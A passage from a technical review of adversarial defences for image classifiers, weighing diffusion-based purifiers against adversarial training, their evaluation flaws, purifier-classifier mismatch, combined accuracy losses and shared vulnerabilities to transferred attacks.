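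On ImageNet, Dai and colleagues report 75.3% accuracy on clean images and 67.6% under AutoAttack at 8/255, twice the usual budget. Blurring without the sharpening step gave 55.9% at that budget. Against unrestricted images from a method called AdvDiff, the full purifier scored 42.2%, compared with 24.8% for DiffPure, but it still failed on more than half of them.

The results at 8/255 probably overstate its robustness. Accuracy was 66.9% under a different attack at 4/255, so doubling the budget seemed to do no extra harm. The attacks also computed gradients only through the diffusion model, because the code for the blurring step blocks them. Dai and colleagues present this as an advantage that greatly improves accuracy under attack, but it gives no lasting protection. Blurring is a simple average with an exact gradient, so an attacker could rewrite that step in a few lines of code to let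 gradients through.

The remainder model suggests what a better test would measure. Researchers could attack the whole system at 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255 with exact gradients averaged over the randomness, and run equally strong attacks on the classifier alone. They could also record how much of each successful perturbation survives purification. If k rises with the budget, the combination will lose its advantage at just the sizes it is meant to cover. (Certified systems such as Dual Randomized Smoothing don't depend on such measurements.)

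### When the purifier and classifier do not match

A purifier can also reduce a classifier's accuracy on pictures that haven't been attacked. Chen and Lu (2025), in *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses*, argue that diffusion purifiers pull pictures towards the data they were trained on, while the classifier has learned to handle a wider range. Classifiers are usually trained on some pictures with altered colours or angles, but diffusion models usually aren't, because they are meant to generate natural-looking pictures. A purifier may therefore make an unusual picture more typical when the classifier would have recognised the original.

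They tested this by recolouring ImageNet photographs to match the colours of 20 other pictures. Accuracy fell about twice as much with three diffusion purifiers as with MAEP, their own purifier, which is trained directly to turn attacked pictures back into clean ones. MAEP also changed ordinary pictures less. Its output scored 0.93 on a standard measure of structural similarity, where 1 means identical, while DiffPure's scored 0.73.

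A recoloured picture is numerically far from the original but still shows the same object, so recolouring tests large, label-preserving changes. The result suggests that r₀ grows as pictures differ more from the purifier's training data, which leaves less of the classifier's tolerance to absorb an attack.

Another of their experiments fits the explanation less well. They used DiffPure with a diffusion model trained on the wrong dataset:

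| Pictures to classify | Diffusion model trained on | No attack | AutoAttack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 89.6% | 89.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 94.5% | 69.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 | 62.0% | 61.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 81.0% | 40.0% |

With mismatched purifiers, accuracy on clean pictures rose almost to the level of the classifier with no purifier. It should have fallen if these purifiers pulled pictures towards the wrong data. They seem to have changed the pictures very little, which would also explain why they removed less of the perturbation.

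All these attacks targeted only the classifier, not the purifier, which is why DiffPure scores 89.5% here and far less in later tests. Chen and Lu chose this setting as the more practical one. Their results are therefore useful evidence about damage to clean and recoloured pictures, but not about robustness to an attacker who knows about the purifier. Chen and Lu also used ordinary classifiers. An adversarially trained classifier might be less affected by the purifier's small errors, or it might do worse because it wasn't trained on purified pictures.

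Training the purifier and classifier together should reduce the mismatch. AToP does this by using the classifier's loss to train the purifier, while Hoang and colleagues trained their classifier on purified images.

### Two losses of accuracy

Adversarial training and purification each lower accuracy on clean pictures, and the losses add up. Adversarial training had already lowered the clean accuracy of CARSO's classifier, and the purifier lowered it by another 5.3 points on CIFAR-10. If the published figures are accurate, CARSO gets more pictures right overall than its classifier alone only when attackers perturb more than 39% of them on CIFAR-10, 17% on CIFAR-100 or 28% on TinyImageNet. If CARSO's true robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is below the classifier's 67.7%, adding the purifier lowers overall accuracy on that dataset however often attacks occur.

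The trade-off from adding purification could be better at large perturbation sizes, because the classifier alone has little accuracy left to lose. But large perturbations need stronger purification, which usually increases both r₀ and the loss on clean images.

The combination also cannot handle perturbations that change the correct label, because under the model, returning the original label still counts as a success.

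### Weaknesses that defences share

Combining defences helps most when they fail on different perturbations. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (July 2026) reported that defences of the same kind often fail on the same perturbations. They designed perturbations using only one defence, then tested them on others. Adversarially trained classifiers shared weaknesses with one another, and so did purifiers. At a budget of 4/255, perturbations made for one purifier succeeded about 80% of the time on average against others based on filtering, compression or diffusion.

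All the purifiers were paired with the same classifier, which may have made transfer easier. Wang and colleagues reply that transfer was still weak between some purifiers, so the purifiers themselves must affect transfer.

An attacker who can't see a private purifier can use a public one as a stand-in, which undermines defences that depend on secrecy and is a risk for LightPure on a mobile device. Choosing at random from a group of similar autoencoders, as Li and colleagues propose, may add less protection than they hope. Stacking several purifiers has the same problem if they all let the same perturbations through.

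A purifier and an adversarially trained classifier belong to different families of defenses, so their weaknesses might overlap less. Wang and colleagues did not test whether attacks transfer between the families. Less overlap would help against an attacker who has to guess how the system works. An attacker with full access can search for a perturbation that gets through the purifier and then fools the classifier, so the combination's robustness against this attacker depends on how well it resists that search.
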